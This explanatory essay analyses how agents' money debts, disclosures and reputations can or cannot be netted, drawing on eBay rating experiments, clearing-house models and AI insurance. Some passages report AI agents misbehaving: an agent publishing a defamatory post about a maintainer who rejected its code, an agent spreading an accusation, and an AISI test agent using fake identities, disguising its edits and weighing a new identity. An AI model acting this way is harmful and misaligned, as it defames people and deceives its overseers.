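eBay once let traders do something close to netting their bad reports. After a sale, the buyer and the seller could each rate the other as positive, neutral or negative, and anyone could see a rating as soon as a trader posted it. Between 2004 and 2008, the two could also agree to withdraw their ratings. This procedure, mutual feedback withdrawal, was meant to encourage traders to put problems right.

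Sellers were already using ratings to retaliate. Bolton and colleagues analyzed about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007. When both sides left a problematic rating, the seller rated second in more than 85% of cases. Sellers who answered a negative rating with a negative rating took a median of 0.77 days, compared with 2.98 days for sellers who gave a negative rating after receiving a positive one. Fear of retaliation probably kept some unhappy buyers from leaving negative ratings. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied in about 21% of transactions, far more than the ratings indicated.

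Mutual withdrawal gave sellers another reason to retaliate. In 2007 an online columnist advised sellers to answer a negative rating with one of their own, because this gave them leverage when they asked for withdrawal. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015), in *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, checked this against 573,567 transactions from June 2007. Sellers who had retaliated against a negative rating asked for withdrawal in 39% of cases, compared with 16% of those who had left no rating, but their requests succeeded less often. Perhaps retaliation made buyers angrier, or the sellers who retaliated were also worse at settling disputes. The eBay data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

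The economists therefore set up laboratory markets with 248 participants in all. In the markets where buyers and sellers rated each other, a buyer decided whether to pay 100 units, and a seller chose a quality between 0% and 100%. Each percentage point of quality cost the seller 1 unit and was worth 3 units to the buyer, so a buyer who paid broke even at about 33%. After they rated each other, the buyer could pay late and the seller could improve the goods. In half of these markets, they could then vote on withdrawing their ratings, and if both agreed, both ratings became positive.

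| Outcome | No withdrawal | Mutual withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers who paid at first | 80% | 57% |
| Average quality at first | 43% | 33% |
| Trades in which both gave a negative rating | 14% | 47% |
| Buyers who never paid but ended with a positive rating | 5% | 50% |
| Sellers with quality under 40% who ended with a positive rating | 2% | 48% |

Many traders gave bad ratings to partners who had treated them well, apparently to have something to bargain with. When two traders had rated each other negatively, they agreed to withdraw the ratings more than half the time.

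A newcomer could not see any of this in the final records. Both traders ended with positive ratings in 64% of trades without withdrawal and 67% with it, so the two kinds of market looked almost the same. Without withdrawal, almost every seller who delivered poor quality ended with a negative rating. With it, nearly half of them ended with a positive one, so later buyers, who had no vote on the withdrawal, lost that warning.

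The option to withdraw ratings did some good. Sellers with a negative rating often improved their goods to get it removed, after which the difference in quality between the two kinds of market was no longer statistically significant. Many buyers who had paid also refused to withdraw a complaint until the seller put things right, even though this meant keeping their own bad rating. In markets where only buyers gave ratings, withdrawal did not make the ratings noticeably less informative, because sellers had no rating of their own to withdraw in exchange. In the published version of the study, *Dispute Resolution or Escalation?*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2018) also conclude that mutual withdrawal escalates disputes.

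eBay changed its system in two steps. In spring 2007 it added detailed seller ratings, which only buyers could give. Sellers saw averages and could not tell who had given which rating, so they had nobody to retaliate against. In a laboratory test, this design increased market efficiency by 27% compared with the old one. Then in 2008 eBay abolished mutual withdrawal and moved to what was essentially a one-sided system. It later let sellers ask buyers to revise their ratings, but for at most five of every 1,000 ratings they received.

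A less drastic change may also work. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets*, Bolton, Breuer and colleagues let each trader withdraw a rating without the other's agreement, which reduced gaming and increased cooperation. A trader with this option has no need to swap a withdrawal for anything, so a withdrawal is more likely to mean that the other side fixed the problem.

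### Retractions and corrections

How much a withdrawal should change a reader's mind depends on why it happened. Suppose a shop thinks there is a 90% chance that C is a reliable carrier. Reliable carriers draw a complaint on 5% of jobs and unreliable ones on 50%. After reading A's complaint, the shop should revise its estimate to

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 47%.

If A admits that it made up the complaint, the shop can go back to 90%. If A withdraws the complaint only because C has withdrawn one about A, the shop has learned nothing about Friday's delivery and should stay at 47%. A second shop that looks C up a week later finds no complaint and, by the same arithmetic, puts the chance at 94%. Trading withdrawals therefore doesn't repair C's standing with the first shop, and it misleads the second.

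Even an honest correction helps only with people who see it, believe it and have not already acted on the false report. A dispute in February 2026 shows how hard it can be to reach them. An AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted code to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions and had reserved this task for beginners. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written, which attacked Shambaugh and accused him of "gatekeeping". The agent later apologized.

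Shambaugh published his own account, but he estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent. These comments generally appeared where people had linked directly to the agent's post rather than to his reply or the full discussion. His estimate is one person's impression of scattered comments, but it suggests that the accusation and the reply reached partly different readers.

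The news site Ars Technica then harmed Shambaugh separately by running an article about the dispute with quotations he had never written or said. The site withdrew the article, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, and admitted that AI had made up the quotations. No agreement between Shambaugh and the agent could have prevented this harm.

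It was also unclear who could have made amends to Shambaugh. The agent's operator came forward in mid-February without giving his name. In a statement that the AI Incident Database reproduces, he denies telling the agent to attack Shambaugh and says he did not review the post before it went up. Nobody has confirmed his account. Shambaugh thinks a human may have prompted the attack, but argues this would make little difference, because one person with a hundred such agents could do the same to thousands of people.

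Agents can also spread an accusation before anyone has time to check it. In one experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posed as an agent's owner, described an invented emergency and told the agent to warn others about a certain person. The agent emailed its entire mailing list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A retraction would have had to reach everyone on the list and anyone they had told. The researchers wanted to see whether agents share judgments about people's reputations with other agents, but this agent was following what it took to be its owner's orders, so the result is not evidence that agents defame people unprompted.

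### Starting again under a new name

A registry of ratings could help agents decide whom to deal with, much as eBay's ratings helped buyers. It would deter bad conduct only if agents had a reason to keep their names. Suppose C's bad record costs it $300 in lost bookings. If a new name costs $5 and C has to offer $100 in discounts to win its first customers, C saves $195 by starting again. A cannot do the same if its name is on a shopfront, so the same bad report can do A more lasting harm than C.

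Customers can protect themselves by distrusting every newcomer, which makes switching to a new name less attractive. But honest newcomers then have to offer the same discounts as C. A registry could instead tie each agent to a verified principal, so that C's operator would keep the same record whatever name its agent used.

On some platforms, agents can easily get new names. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) reports that security researchers traced Moltbook's agents to about 17,000 human owners, or 88 agents per owner. Because the site did not limit registrations, a single agent could open hundreds of thousands of accounts. New accounts can be used to invent praise as well as to escape blame. eBay's score counted only ratings from different traders, but this offers little protection if one owner can trade under 88 names.

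Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, argues that agents will learn to game any reputation system that no institution enforces. He cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of agents became deceptive during crises, but that figure covers deception in general, not rigged ratings specifically. Ruan also works for a foundation that promotes its own enforcement system and token. The eBay experiments support his conclusion better, since people gamed the ratings as soon as the rules made it worthwhile.

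The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has seen an agent use false identities outside a simulation. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes how an agent in a cybersecurity test tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several fake identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, and it does not know how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario, so the incident does not show how often agents would do this in ordinary use.

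### Blame for a shared model

A bad report about one agent can also harm other agents built on the same model. If B's agent leaks a forecast, A may reasonably trust other agents on that model a little less, since they may share the fault. Those agents' principals then lose business over a dispute they had no part in.

Such blame can easily go too far, because an agent's conduct also depends on its instructions, tools and situation. In Ogundoyin and Ikram's leakage tests, for example, the leakage rate varied greatly with the software framework. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its tests, 17 of them from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. But most of the 19 came from a single agent's sustained effort, so the count is weaker evidence about other agents on that model than it seems.

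Outsiders may also not know which model to blame. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several models. A customer who wanted to avoid the model that wrote the attack could not have identified it from the agent's name.

If A and C run on the same model, each damages its own reputation by complaining about the other. Suppose a public complaint costs the agent it names $100 in lost business and costs every other agent on that model $20. When A complains about C, C loses $100 and A loses $20. When C retaliates with its own complaint, A loses another $100 and C another $20. Each has then lost $120, and any other agent on the model has lost $40 despite taking no part in the dispute.

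## How much of a mixed set of exposures netting removes

Two exposures cancel only if they share a unit and one is the opposite of the other. Most exposures that agents create do not meet both conditions.

| Exposure | Unit | Does an opposite exist? | Who can be harmed | Does it expire? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Dollars, or tokens of one kind | Yes, an equal debt the other way | The creditor | When the debtor pays |
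| Compute credits | Hours on a given chip | Yes, if chip, provider and date match | The agent due the hours | On use, or at the end of the term |
| Disclosures | Facts, or bits about one secret | No | The secret's owner and the people it describes | Sometimes, as the information goes stale |
| Reversible actions | The state of one file or record | Yes, but only a further action on the same thing | Anyone who relies on the file or record | When someone restores it, if nobody has acted on the change |
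| Irreversible actions | The particular thing lost | No | Its owner, and sometimes strangers | No |
| Commitments | The actions a promise still allows | No, only release by consent | The party promised, and anyone else entitled to enforce | At the end of the term |
| Reputation | What each observer believes | No | The agent named, its principal and others on the same model | Slowly, as new evidence arrives |

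Only money and standardized compute credits can be netted. A reversible action can be undone, but not by a second agent's mistake somewhere else. Disclosed information goes stale whether or not anyone disclosed anything in return, so its expiry is not a form of netting either.

### One hundred exchanges

Suppose A and B make 100 payments of $10, and each is equally likely to go in either direction. The gross total is $1,000. Each payment has a variance of 10² = 100, and the variances of independent payments add, so the final balance has a variance of 10,000 and a standard deviation of $100. The expected size of the balance, ignoring its direction, is about √(2/π), or 0.8, times the standard deviation, which is about $80.

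If each payment also comes with a new piece of information, the two totals soon diverge.

| Exchanges | Gross payments | Expected net balance | Share of payments netted away | Disclosures remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | 0% | 1 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $80 | 92% | 100 |
| 10,000 | $100,000 | $798 | 99.2% | 10,000 |

Gross payments grow in proportion to the number of exchanges, but the balance grows only with its square root. More trade therefore makes netting more effective for money and does nothing for disclosures. (The count leaves out messages that only repeat earlier ones.)

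Netting on this scale happens in finance. *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), by ISDA, the trade association for privately negotiated derivatives, reports that netting reduced exposures at current market values by 85.3% at the end of 2025, to $3.4 trillion before counting collateral.

Agents may not come close to this, because the calculation assumes that payments are equally likely to go either way. If 60 of every 100 payments went from A to B on average, the expected balance would be about $200. If all the payments went from A to B, the balance would be $1,000 and netting would remove nothing. Ling and colleagues found that x402 payments very rarely run both ways.

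The share of the combined exposure from payments and disclosures that netting removes depends on how much each disclosure costs its owner. If the average cost is v dollars, the gross exposure after 100 exchanges is 1,000 + 100v dollars, and netting removes about $920 of it.

| Cost of each disclosure | Gross exposure | Share that netting removes |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,100 | 84% |
| $10 | $2,000 | 46% |
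| $100 | $11,000 | 8% |

Even if the payments cancelled perfectly, netting could remove at most 50% of the total when each disclosure is priced at $10. The percentage of a mixed set that netting removes therefore depends on the price assigned to the exposures it cannot remove.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve System economists writing in their own names, doubt that such a price can be justified. They think no exchange rate between an exposed customer record, a dollar and a breach of regulations is defensible, and that choosing one hides a value judgment inside a constant. They therefore represent harm as a vector, a list with a separate entry for each kind. Courts and insurers do put prices on leaks, so the objection is too strong if it means that money can never compensate for a leak. But it is a good reason to report the netted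 money and the remaining disclosures separately.

### Clearing one class among several

The 100 payments were all of one type. When parties owe each other money on several types of contract, a clearing house that takes only one type can increase what they stand to lose. Duffie and Zhu (2011), in *Does a Central Clearing Counterparty Reduce Counterparty Risk?*, worked out when this happens.

In a 2009 draft, Duffie and Zhu give an example with two dealers. The first could lose $100 million to the second on credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults. The second could lose $150 million to the first on interest-rate swaps. If they net the two exposures, the most either could lose to the other is $50 million. If a clearing house takes over only the credit default swaps, the second dealer could lose the full $150 million because nothing offsets it.

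A clearing house also brings a benefit, because each dealer can now net its credit default swaps across all the other dealers. To compare the two effects, the model has N parties, and every pair trades in each of K classes of contract. The amount one party would lose to another on a class is normally distributed around zero, and a negative amount means that the other party would lose. These amounts are independent across pairs and classes and all have the same standard deviation, σ. The model ignores collateral and treats a dollar due from the clearing house as no safer than a dollar due from a dealer.

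A party can lose only when it is owed money, so only positive balances count. For a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation s, the expected positive part is s/√(2π). Without clearing, each party nets K classes with each of N − 1 others, and the standard deviation of each balance is σ√K. Its total expected exposure is

(N − 1) σ√K / √(2π).

If a clearing house takes one class, the party nets N − 1 positions in that class into one balance and still nets the other K − 1 classes with each party separately. Its total becomes

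[σ√(N − 1) + (N − 1) σ√(K − 1)] / √(2π).

Clearing helps if the second total is smaller than the first. Cancelling the common factors and writing a for 1/√(N − 1), this means

a + √(K − 1) < √K.

Moving a to the right and squaring both sides gives K − 1 < K − 2a√K + a², so √K < (1 + a²)/(2a). Squaring again and substituting for a gives the condition

K < N² / (4(N − 1)).

For 12 parties, the right side is 144/44, or about 3.3, so clearing one class helps only if there are at most three classes. The next table gives each party's expected exposure with 12 parties and σ = $100.

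| Classes | No clearing | One class cleared | All classes cleared together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $439 | $132 | $132 |
| 3 | $760 | $753 | $229 |
| 4 | $878 | $892 | $265 |

With three classes, clearing one of them reduces the exposure by only $7, and with four, clearing one increases it by $14. Clearing all four together cuts the exposure by 70%, because the clearing house can then net across both parties and classes. Four separate clearing houses would leave $529 of exposure, twice as much as a single one. Duffie and Zhu prove that separate clearing houses always leave more exposure than one that clears the same classes together.

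The threshold of three classes is less reliable than the advice to keep classes together. Cont and Kokholm (2013), in *Central Clearing of OTC Derivatives*, applied the model to the sizes of real derivatives markets. With equal risk per dollar and no correlation between classes, a clearing house for one class needed at least 461 members before it reduced exposure. When they made the cleared class three times as risky per dollar as the others, it needed 54. Adding a correlation of 10% between classes lowered the number to 17, because classes that move together offset each other less, so dealers lose less netting when they are separated. Cont and Kokholm conclude that with realistic figures, clearing reduces the exposures between dealers.

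Neither model closely matches agents, because both assume that every party trades with every other, while agents' payments mostly go to a few hubs. *Network Structure and Counterparty Credit Risk* (2015) extends the comparison to networks of any shape and to other probability distributions. It finds that five classes require at least 18 participants under its assumptions, close to the 19 that Duffie and Zhu's formula gives. Applying it to agents would require data on who owes what to whom.

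A clearing body for agents should avoid splitting up debts that already offset each other. If A owes B dollars for goods and B owes A dollars for advertising, clearing only the debt for goods could leave A more exposed than before.

Disclosures don't net even between two parties, unlike every class of exposure in Duffie and Zhu's model. In that model, a class left outside the clearing house still nets between each pair of parties, because what one is owed the other owes. If B knows A's forecast and A knows B's wholesale costs, both are exposed, and neither exposure offsets the other. Moving disclosures to the clearing body therefore loses no netting between pairs and gains none across the group, so they add the same amount to a party's total with or without clearing and drop out of the inequality.

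### TradeMech

*TradeMech* (Aronoff, Townsend and Virza, 2026) proposes a way to net as much money owed as possible without a clearing house, while each party remains exposed only to those it chose to trade with. Existing methods change who bears the risk of a default. Suppose one firm owes a second $1 and the second owes a third $1. A clearing house acting as central counterparty takes on the risk of both debts. Trade compression, which cancels redundant contracts, has the first firm owe the third directly, so the third now depends on a firm it may never have dealt with.

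TradeMech first nets the trades between each pair of parties. It then divides what remains into cycles, in which the same amount goes all the way around, and chains, in which an amount passes from one end to the other. The three agents' debts of $900, $800 and $700 can be divided as follows:

- a cycle of $700 from A to B to C and back to A, which nobody has to pay
- a chain of $100 from A through B to C
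- a chain of $100 from A to B.

A pays $200, and B and C receive $100 each, as they would with a clearing house. Cancelling the cycle alone removes $2,100 of the $2,400. This cancellation is what *Deepening the Secondary Market* (2026) calls multilateral set-off, which extinguishes debts against one another rather than replacing them with new net debts.

Before anything settles, each party must lock the net amount it owes in escrow. If A fails to lock the $100 that should reach C, TradeMech restores that part of A's original debt to B, and B has to pay C $100 itself. C therefore still depends on B, as it did when it agreed to carry B's goods. The agents need to lock only $200 in total, compared with the $2,400 that Circle's Gateway service would require. (Aronoff and colleagues support the method with proofs and a worked example, not with a trial in a market.)

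The method applies only to markets in which parties trade one or two fungible objects, such as government bonds and the money that pays for them. B can drop out of the middle of a chain because the $100 it receives is as good as the $100 it passes on. In the circle of disclosures, B receives a forecast and passes on customers' addresses, so there is no common amount to cancel.

Escrow would not work for disclosures either. A cannot spend $100 while it is locked, but B could lock one copy of the forecast and keep using another. TradeMech could handle identical compute hours, but it would leave exposures from an agent's secrets and promises unchanged.

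### When B fails

Now suppose that B, the wholesaler, becomes insolvent before anyone pays. B is due $900 from A and owes C $800.

Without clearing, B's liquidator can collect the full $900 from A, while C has to claim its $800 alongside B's other creditors. If creditors receive 25 cents on the dollar, C gets $200 and loses $600. C still owes A $700.

If a clearing body took on the debts before B got into trouble, close-out combines B's two positions into one, and the clearing body owes B's estate $100. A pays $200, which the clearing body divides between C and the liquidator, and C loses nothing. Squire notes in a paper on clearinghouses and bankruptcy that this kind of set-off shifts money between creditors without increasing the total they receive, but pays them sooner.

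Close-out has now settled everything the three agents owe each other in money. It has not settled the rest.

| Exposure | Position after close-out |
|---|---|
| B's two money debts | One payment of $100 to B's estate |
| A's demand forecast | Still on B's servers, now under the liquidator's control |
| B's customers' addresses | Still with C, though B's staff may no longer be there to check how C uses them |
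| C's route capacity | Still with A |
| B's promise to keep the forecast secret | Harder to enforce, because B may be unable to pay damages |
| C's promise to serve B first | Of little use to B, which has stopped trading |

Some of these exposures have grown. While B was in business, it had a reputation to protect and money to lose if it leaked the forecast. A liquidator sells what it can to pay B's creditors, and might sell a computer that holds a copy of the forecast.

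Clearing can make A worse off. Suppose that before B failed, it leaked the forecast, which cost A $300. Without clearing, under English insolvency rules, the liquidator would estimate A's claim for breach of contract and subtract it from the $900 that A owes. A would pay $600, recovering its loss in full. With clearing, A owes the clearing body, but its claim for the leak is still against B. A pays its net $200 in full, claims $300 from B's estate and receives $75. A loses $225 because clearing separated two claims that would otherwise have offset each other.

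This is the problem in Duffie and Zhu's two-dealer example, with a damages claim in place of the interest-rate swaps. Clearing protects C from losing $600 and costs A $225, so the three may still prefer it as a group. The clearing body could also avoid A's loss by including damages claims in the net balance, but only after someone had put a dollar value on the leak.

### What a small balance leaves out

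Just before B failed, it was owed a net $100. A clearing body that looked only at balances would have ranked B as a member that could cost it nothing. The balance accurately measured what the clearing body could lose on these debts, but not what A could lose because B held its forecast, or what B's customers could lose because C held their addresses.

A small balance can also change quickly, because it is the difference between larger numbers. If A's debt to B rose by 10%, from $900 to $990, B's balance would rise by 90%, from $100 to $190. The same thing can happen in large markets. Banks' net credit exposure from derivatives rose by $84.1 billion, or 34.8%, in the first quarter of 2026, according to the *Quarterly Report on Bank Trading and Derivatives Activities* (2026) from the OCC, the US regulator of national banks.

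Some debts are never included in netting. *Credit Default Swap Clearing Plan Won't Work*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the 2009 draft, includes Duffie's point that a clearing house can clear only standard transactions. Most of the credit default swaps sold by AIG, an insurer that collapsed in 2008, were not standard, so a clearing house would not have taken them. An agent that promises one customer a custom service may owe money that is just as hard to clear.

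Adding up the disclosures separately solves only part of the problem, because the total doesn't show whether the harms would happen together. If 100 secrets each have a 1% chance of leaking, the expected number of leaks is one. With independent risks, there is a 63% chance of at least one leak, but many leaks at once are very unlikely. If the agents holding the secrets share a fault in the same model, there could instead be a 1% chance that all 100 leak together. Nagaraj and Lee argue that this kind of shared exposure doesn't shrink as the number of agents grows. Their figures are illustrative, but the argument requires only that a fault affect every agent on the model.

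The flow of money might still indicate how much the parties depend on each other. A shop that buys $900 of goods a week from B has probably told B more about its plans than one that buys $9, and it would have more trouble replacing B. A clearing body already has payment records and may have no access to private messages, so even a rough indicator would be useful.

This is a fair argument for looking at gross payments, but not net ones. If A and B pay each other $500 a week, the net balance is zero. It stays zero if both payments double, although the two now rely on each other more and probably exchange more information.

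Gross payments are also a poor guide to the size of a particular disclosure. The average x402 payment is well under a dollar, yet a request at that price can contain a password or a medical record, while a $10,000 order for cleaning products may reveal little more than a delivery address. Payments also do not identify everyone who holds the information. If B forwards the forecast to a consultant, a clearing body would find no payments from A to the consultant.

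The clearing body could use gross payments to decide which relationships to inspect first, then ask what each agent holds and can do. Nagaraj and Lee call the reach of an agent's actions its "blast radius" and measure it in the records, accounts, systems or dollars those actions could affect. If B's list has 4,000 customers, C's blast radius includes 4,000 addresses, whether C's balance is $100 or zero. The clearing body could cap that number, but it could not meaningfully add the addresses to A's single forecast, because the two are in different units.

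## Turning non-monetary harms into money claims

Pricing C's 4,000 addresses and A's forecast would put them in the same unit. Courts already price non-monetary harms when they award money for libel, lost limbs and deaths, and Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation lets people claim compensation for misuse of their data even when the damage is not financial. Insurers sell cover against many of the same harms, and companies often agree in advance how much they will owe for a late delivery or a leak. One could therefore reasonably object that almost any exposure can become a money claim, and that a clearing body can net money claims regardless of what caused them.

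The objection is right about the claims. Damages can cancel other debts once their amount is certain. Leaving them out of the balance can be costly, as it was for A when B leaked A's forecast and then failed. But netting the claims does not reduce the harm that gave rise to them, and some harms are hard to price.

### Two leaks at $50,000 each

Suppose A and B agree that each will pay the other $50,000 for every confidential record it leaks. A leaks one of B's records and B leaks one of A's. Each now owes the other $50,000, so the debts cancel and neither pays anything, but both records are still public.

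It may seem that netting has let both companies off. But let a be the number of records that A leaks and b the number that B leaks. A's net payment to B is

$50,000 × (a − b),

and a negative result means that B pays A. One more leak by A raises a by 1 and costs A another $50,000, whatever b is.

| Leaks by A | Leaks by B | Net payment | Records leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | A pays $50,000 | 3 |
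| 2 | 2 | None | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | None | 20 |

Netting therefore leaves the deterrent intact as long as A and B act separately and the contract doesn't limit liability. If the contract capped each company's total liability at $100,000, A would pay nothing extra for its third leak.

The deterrent can fail if the two companies cooperate. Suppose a data broker offers $10,000 for any record. If A alone sells one of B's, it gains $10,000 and owes $50,000. If each sells one of the other's, the debts cancel and each keeps its $10,000. Whether the companies would want this deal depends on who bears the harm from the leaks. If each company suffers $50,000 of harm when its record is leaked, both end up $40,000 worse off and neither would agree. But suppose the records describe customers, who bear $48,000 of the harm from each leak while the company bears $2,000. Each company then gains $8,000, and the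 customers bear $96,000 of harm in total.

Even if both leaks were accidents rather than collusion, the companies' claims would cancel, and the customers would get nothing unless they brought their own claims. The contract could instead make the $50,000 payable to the people the record describes. A would then owe B's customers, and B would owe A's customers. These debts are not mutual, so they would not cancel, and selling a record would again cost more than it earned.

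### The Agentic Risk Standard

The most detailed plan for paying compensation when agents fail is the Agentic Risk Standard, released in April 2026. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of rules for holding fees, posting collateral and settling claims. The researchers are from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two companies in the agent business, one of which, T54 Labs, publishes the code.

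The standard treats jobs differently according to what the user must hand over before seeing the result. For a slide deck or a report, the user risks only the fee. The user and the agent first sign an agreement that fixes the task, the fee, the deadline and the test for success. The user then places the fee in escrow with a third party. When the agent delivers, an evaluator applies the test, and the fee goes to the agent if the work passes or back to the user if it fails.

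Escrow is not enough when the agent needs the user's money to do the job. In the paper's example, a user called Andy wants an agent to change $10 into Canadian dollars. The job then runs as follows:

1. Andy and the agent agree on a $2 fee, which goes into escrow.
2. The agent asks an underwriter, a party that takes on risk for a price, to cover the $10. The underwriter quotes a premium of $0.20 and asks the agent for $1 in collateral.
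3. Andy pays the premium and the agent locks up the collateral. If either refuses, the job stops unless Andy signs a statement that he accepts the whole risk.
4. Andy or the underwriter approves the release of the $10. If an assistant program is acting for Andy, it has to approve as well.
5. The agent changes the money and submits the bank's receipt.
6. The evaluator checks the receipt. If the job succeeded, the agent receives its fee and gets its collateral back. If it failed in a way that the policy covers, Andy gets the fee back and can claim his loss up to the policy limit, and the agent can forfeit its collateral.

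Payments could travel over x402, but x402 has no escrow, so the standard would need its own vaults to hold the money.

Hua and colleagues tested the second kind of job in a simulation of 5,000 transactions. The typical sum at risk was about $55, and agents failed 15% of the time on average. Riskier agents had to post more collateral. An agent agreed to post it 90% of the time when the amount was negligible and 10% of the time when it equaled the whole sum at risk. If the agent refused, the user went ahead without cover in half the cases. Users estimated their expected loss from 100 of the agent's past jobs and bought cover when the premium was lower than that.

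When the underwriter knew each agent's true failure rate and charged only the expected cost of claims, users bought cover for 44.6% of jobs and their losses fell by 61%. The underwriter lost $1,412. That price only breaks even on average, so a few large failures in a single run can cause a loss. With a 10% higher premium, the underwriter made $3,419. Doubling the premium cut take-up to 12.6% of jobs, and users' losses fell by only 24%. Across these prices, 12% to 23% of failures were prevented, mainly because some risky agents refused to post collateral and their jobs did not go ahead. These refusals also stopped jobs that would have succeeded.

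These results overstate the benefit to users. The measure of users' losses leaves out the premiums they paid, so the 61% is not a net saving. The simulation also lets a bankrupt underwriter keep paying claims. Users' losses fell the most, by up to 91%, when the underwriter badly underestimated the risk and underpriced cover. In the extreme case, it ended $67,483 in debt, so real users would have received only part of what it owed them. Hua and colleagues present the simulation as a stress test and did not fit it to real failure rates, so it is better evidence of how premiums and collateral interact than of how much protection a user would get.

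In a footnote, the paper describes extending the standard to non-monetary assets as "straightforward" but "highly context-dependent and personalized". "Straightforward" fits the settlement steps. If A and B have agreed that a leak costs $50,000, the standard could lock up collateral, collect evidence and pay the claim with few changes.

Non-monetary losses are hard to value, and the underwriter needs a value because it pays the smaller of the loss and the policy limit. Andy's loss appears on a bank statement and cannot exceed $10. A's loss from a leaked forecast depends on what its rivals do over the following months, and may appear after the claims deadline. Hua and colleagues later acknowledge that privacy harm and defamation have no agreed measure in money, and they identify risk modeling, rather than settlement, as the bottleneck. The simulation does not test the extension to non-monetary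 harms, because the loss from each failure exactly equaled the sum released and everyone learned the outcome at once.

### Obstacles to a reliable price

Agreeing damages in advance avoids the problem that a disputed loss is too uncertain to set off, but courts do not enforce every agreed figure. In England, the Supreme Court held in *Cavendish Square v Makdessi* (2015) that a sum payable on breach is an unenforceable penalty if it is out of all proportion to the other party's legitimate interest in performance. In the companion case, *ParkingEye v Beavis*, it upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a free car park, although the operator had not shown that the overstay cost it anything. American courts generally look more closely at loss. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of US law, requires the sum to be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and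 the difficulty of proving it.

The cost of a leak is very hard to prove, which helps A and B. But $50,000 for one delivery address might fail either test. Suppose a court upheld A's $50,000 claim against B but reduced B's claim against A to the $3,000 loss it could prove. B would then owe A $47,000, even though a clearing body that relied on the contract had recorded a balance of zero.

Damages that fairly compensate A for the leaks it can prove may be too low to discourage leaking, because some leaks are never traced. If A can identify the source of only one leak in ten, agreed damages of $50,000 give B an expected cost of $5,000 for selling a record, less than the $10,000 the broker pays. Agreed damages would have to exceed $100,000 to deter the sale, and an American court might refuse to enforce that sum if a leak usually costs A about $50,000.

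Some leaks are so rare that past losses give an insurer little basis for pricing them. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a leak that costs $50 million, for an expected loss of $5,000 a year. An insurer that watches 1,000 such agents for a year will probably see no leak. But if the true risk were 3 in 1,000, the expected loss would be $150,000 a year, and the insurer would still have about a 5% chance of seeing no leak. A year without leaks is therefore consistent with premiums that differ by a factor of 30.

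The Geneva Association (2026), a research body for the insurance industry, names excessive maximum losses, large average losses and unequal information as the main obstacles to insuring generative AI. Losses that occur together are even harder to insure. Rosanes, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, reports a scenario in which a severe AI event causes about $100 billion in direct losses. The scenario, which is not a forecast, comes from a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which certifies and insures agents and so has an interest in selling cover. Insurers have withdrawn after a shock before. After the attacks of September 11 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, they restricted terrorism cover until governments agreed to back it.

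A $50,000 claim is worth less if the deployer that owes it has only $20,000. The deployer also has less reason to be careful, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986. Suppose B has a 10% chance of leaking A's record and could remove that risk with a $4,000 filter. If B can pay the full $50,000, the filter is worth buying because it saves B an expected $5,000. If B has only $20,000 to lose, the filter saves it an expected $2,000, so B is better off taking the risk.

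A clearing body could ask B for $50,000 in margin, but B does not have it. The body would then have to exclude B or require a richer party to guarantee B's obligations. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends compulsory insurance for some uses of AI in the United States and strict liability (liability even without fault) for some harms. An insurer could then make the filter a condition of cover, but this would help only if one were willing to sell B a policy.

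### What insurers covered and excluded in 2025 and 2026

Verisk, whose ISO unit writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI, dated January 2026. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) gives Verisk's descriptions of them.

| Form | Harm it excludes | Part of the policy |
|---|---|---|
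| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | Commercial general liability |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only | Commercial general liability |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage | Products and completed operations |

In a standard American policy, "personal and advertising injury" includes libel and publishing material that violates someone's privacy. An agent causes these harms when it posts a false accusation or leaks a customer's details. Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that the exclusion forms define generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. An agent built on a language model fits that definition.

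Nobody yet knows how many policies contain the exclusions. A vice president at Verisk who helped write them told Insurance Journal in July that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them. LaPorte (2026) writes in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?* that insurers in all 50 states have won approval to exclude AI from standard liability policies. Approval does not require an insurer to use the exclusions.

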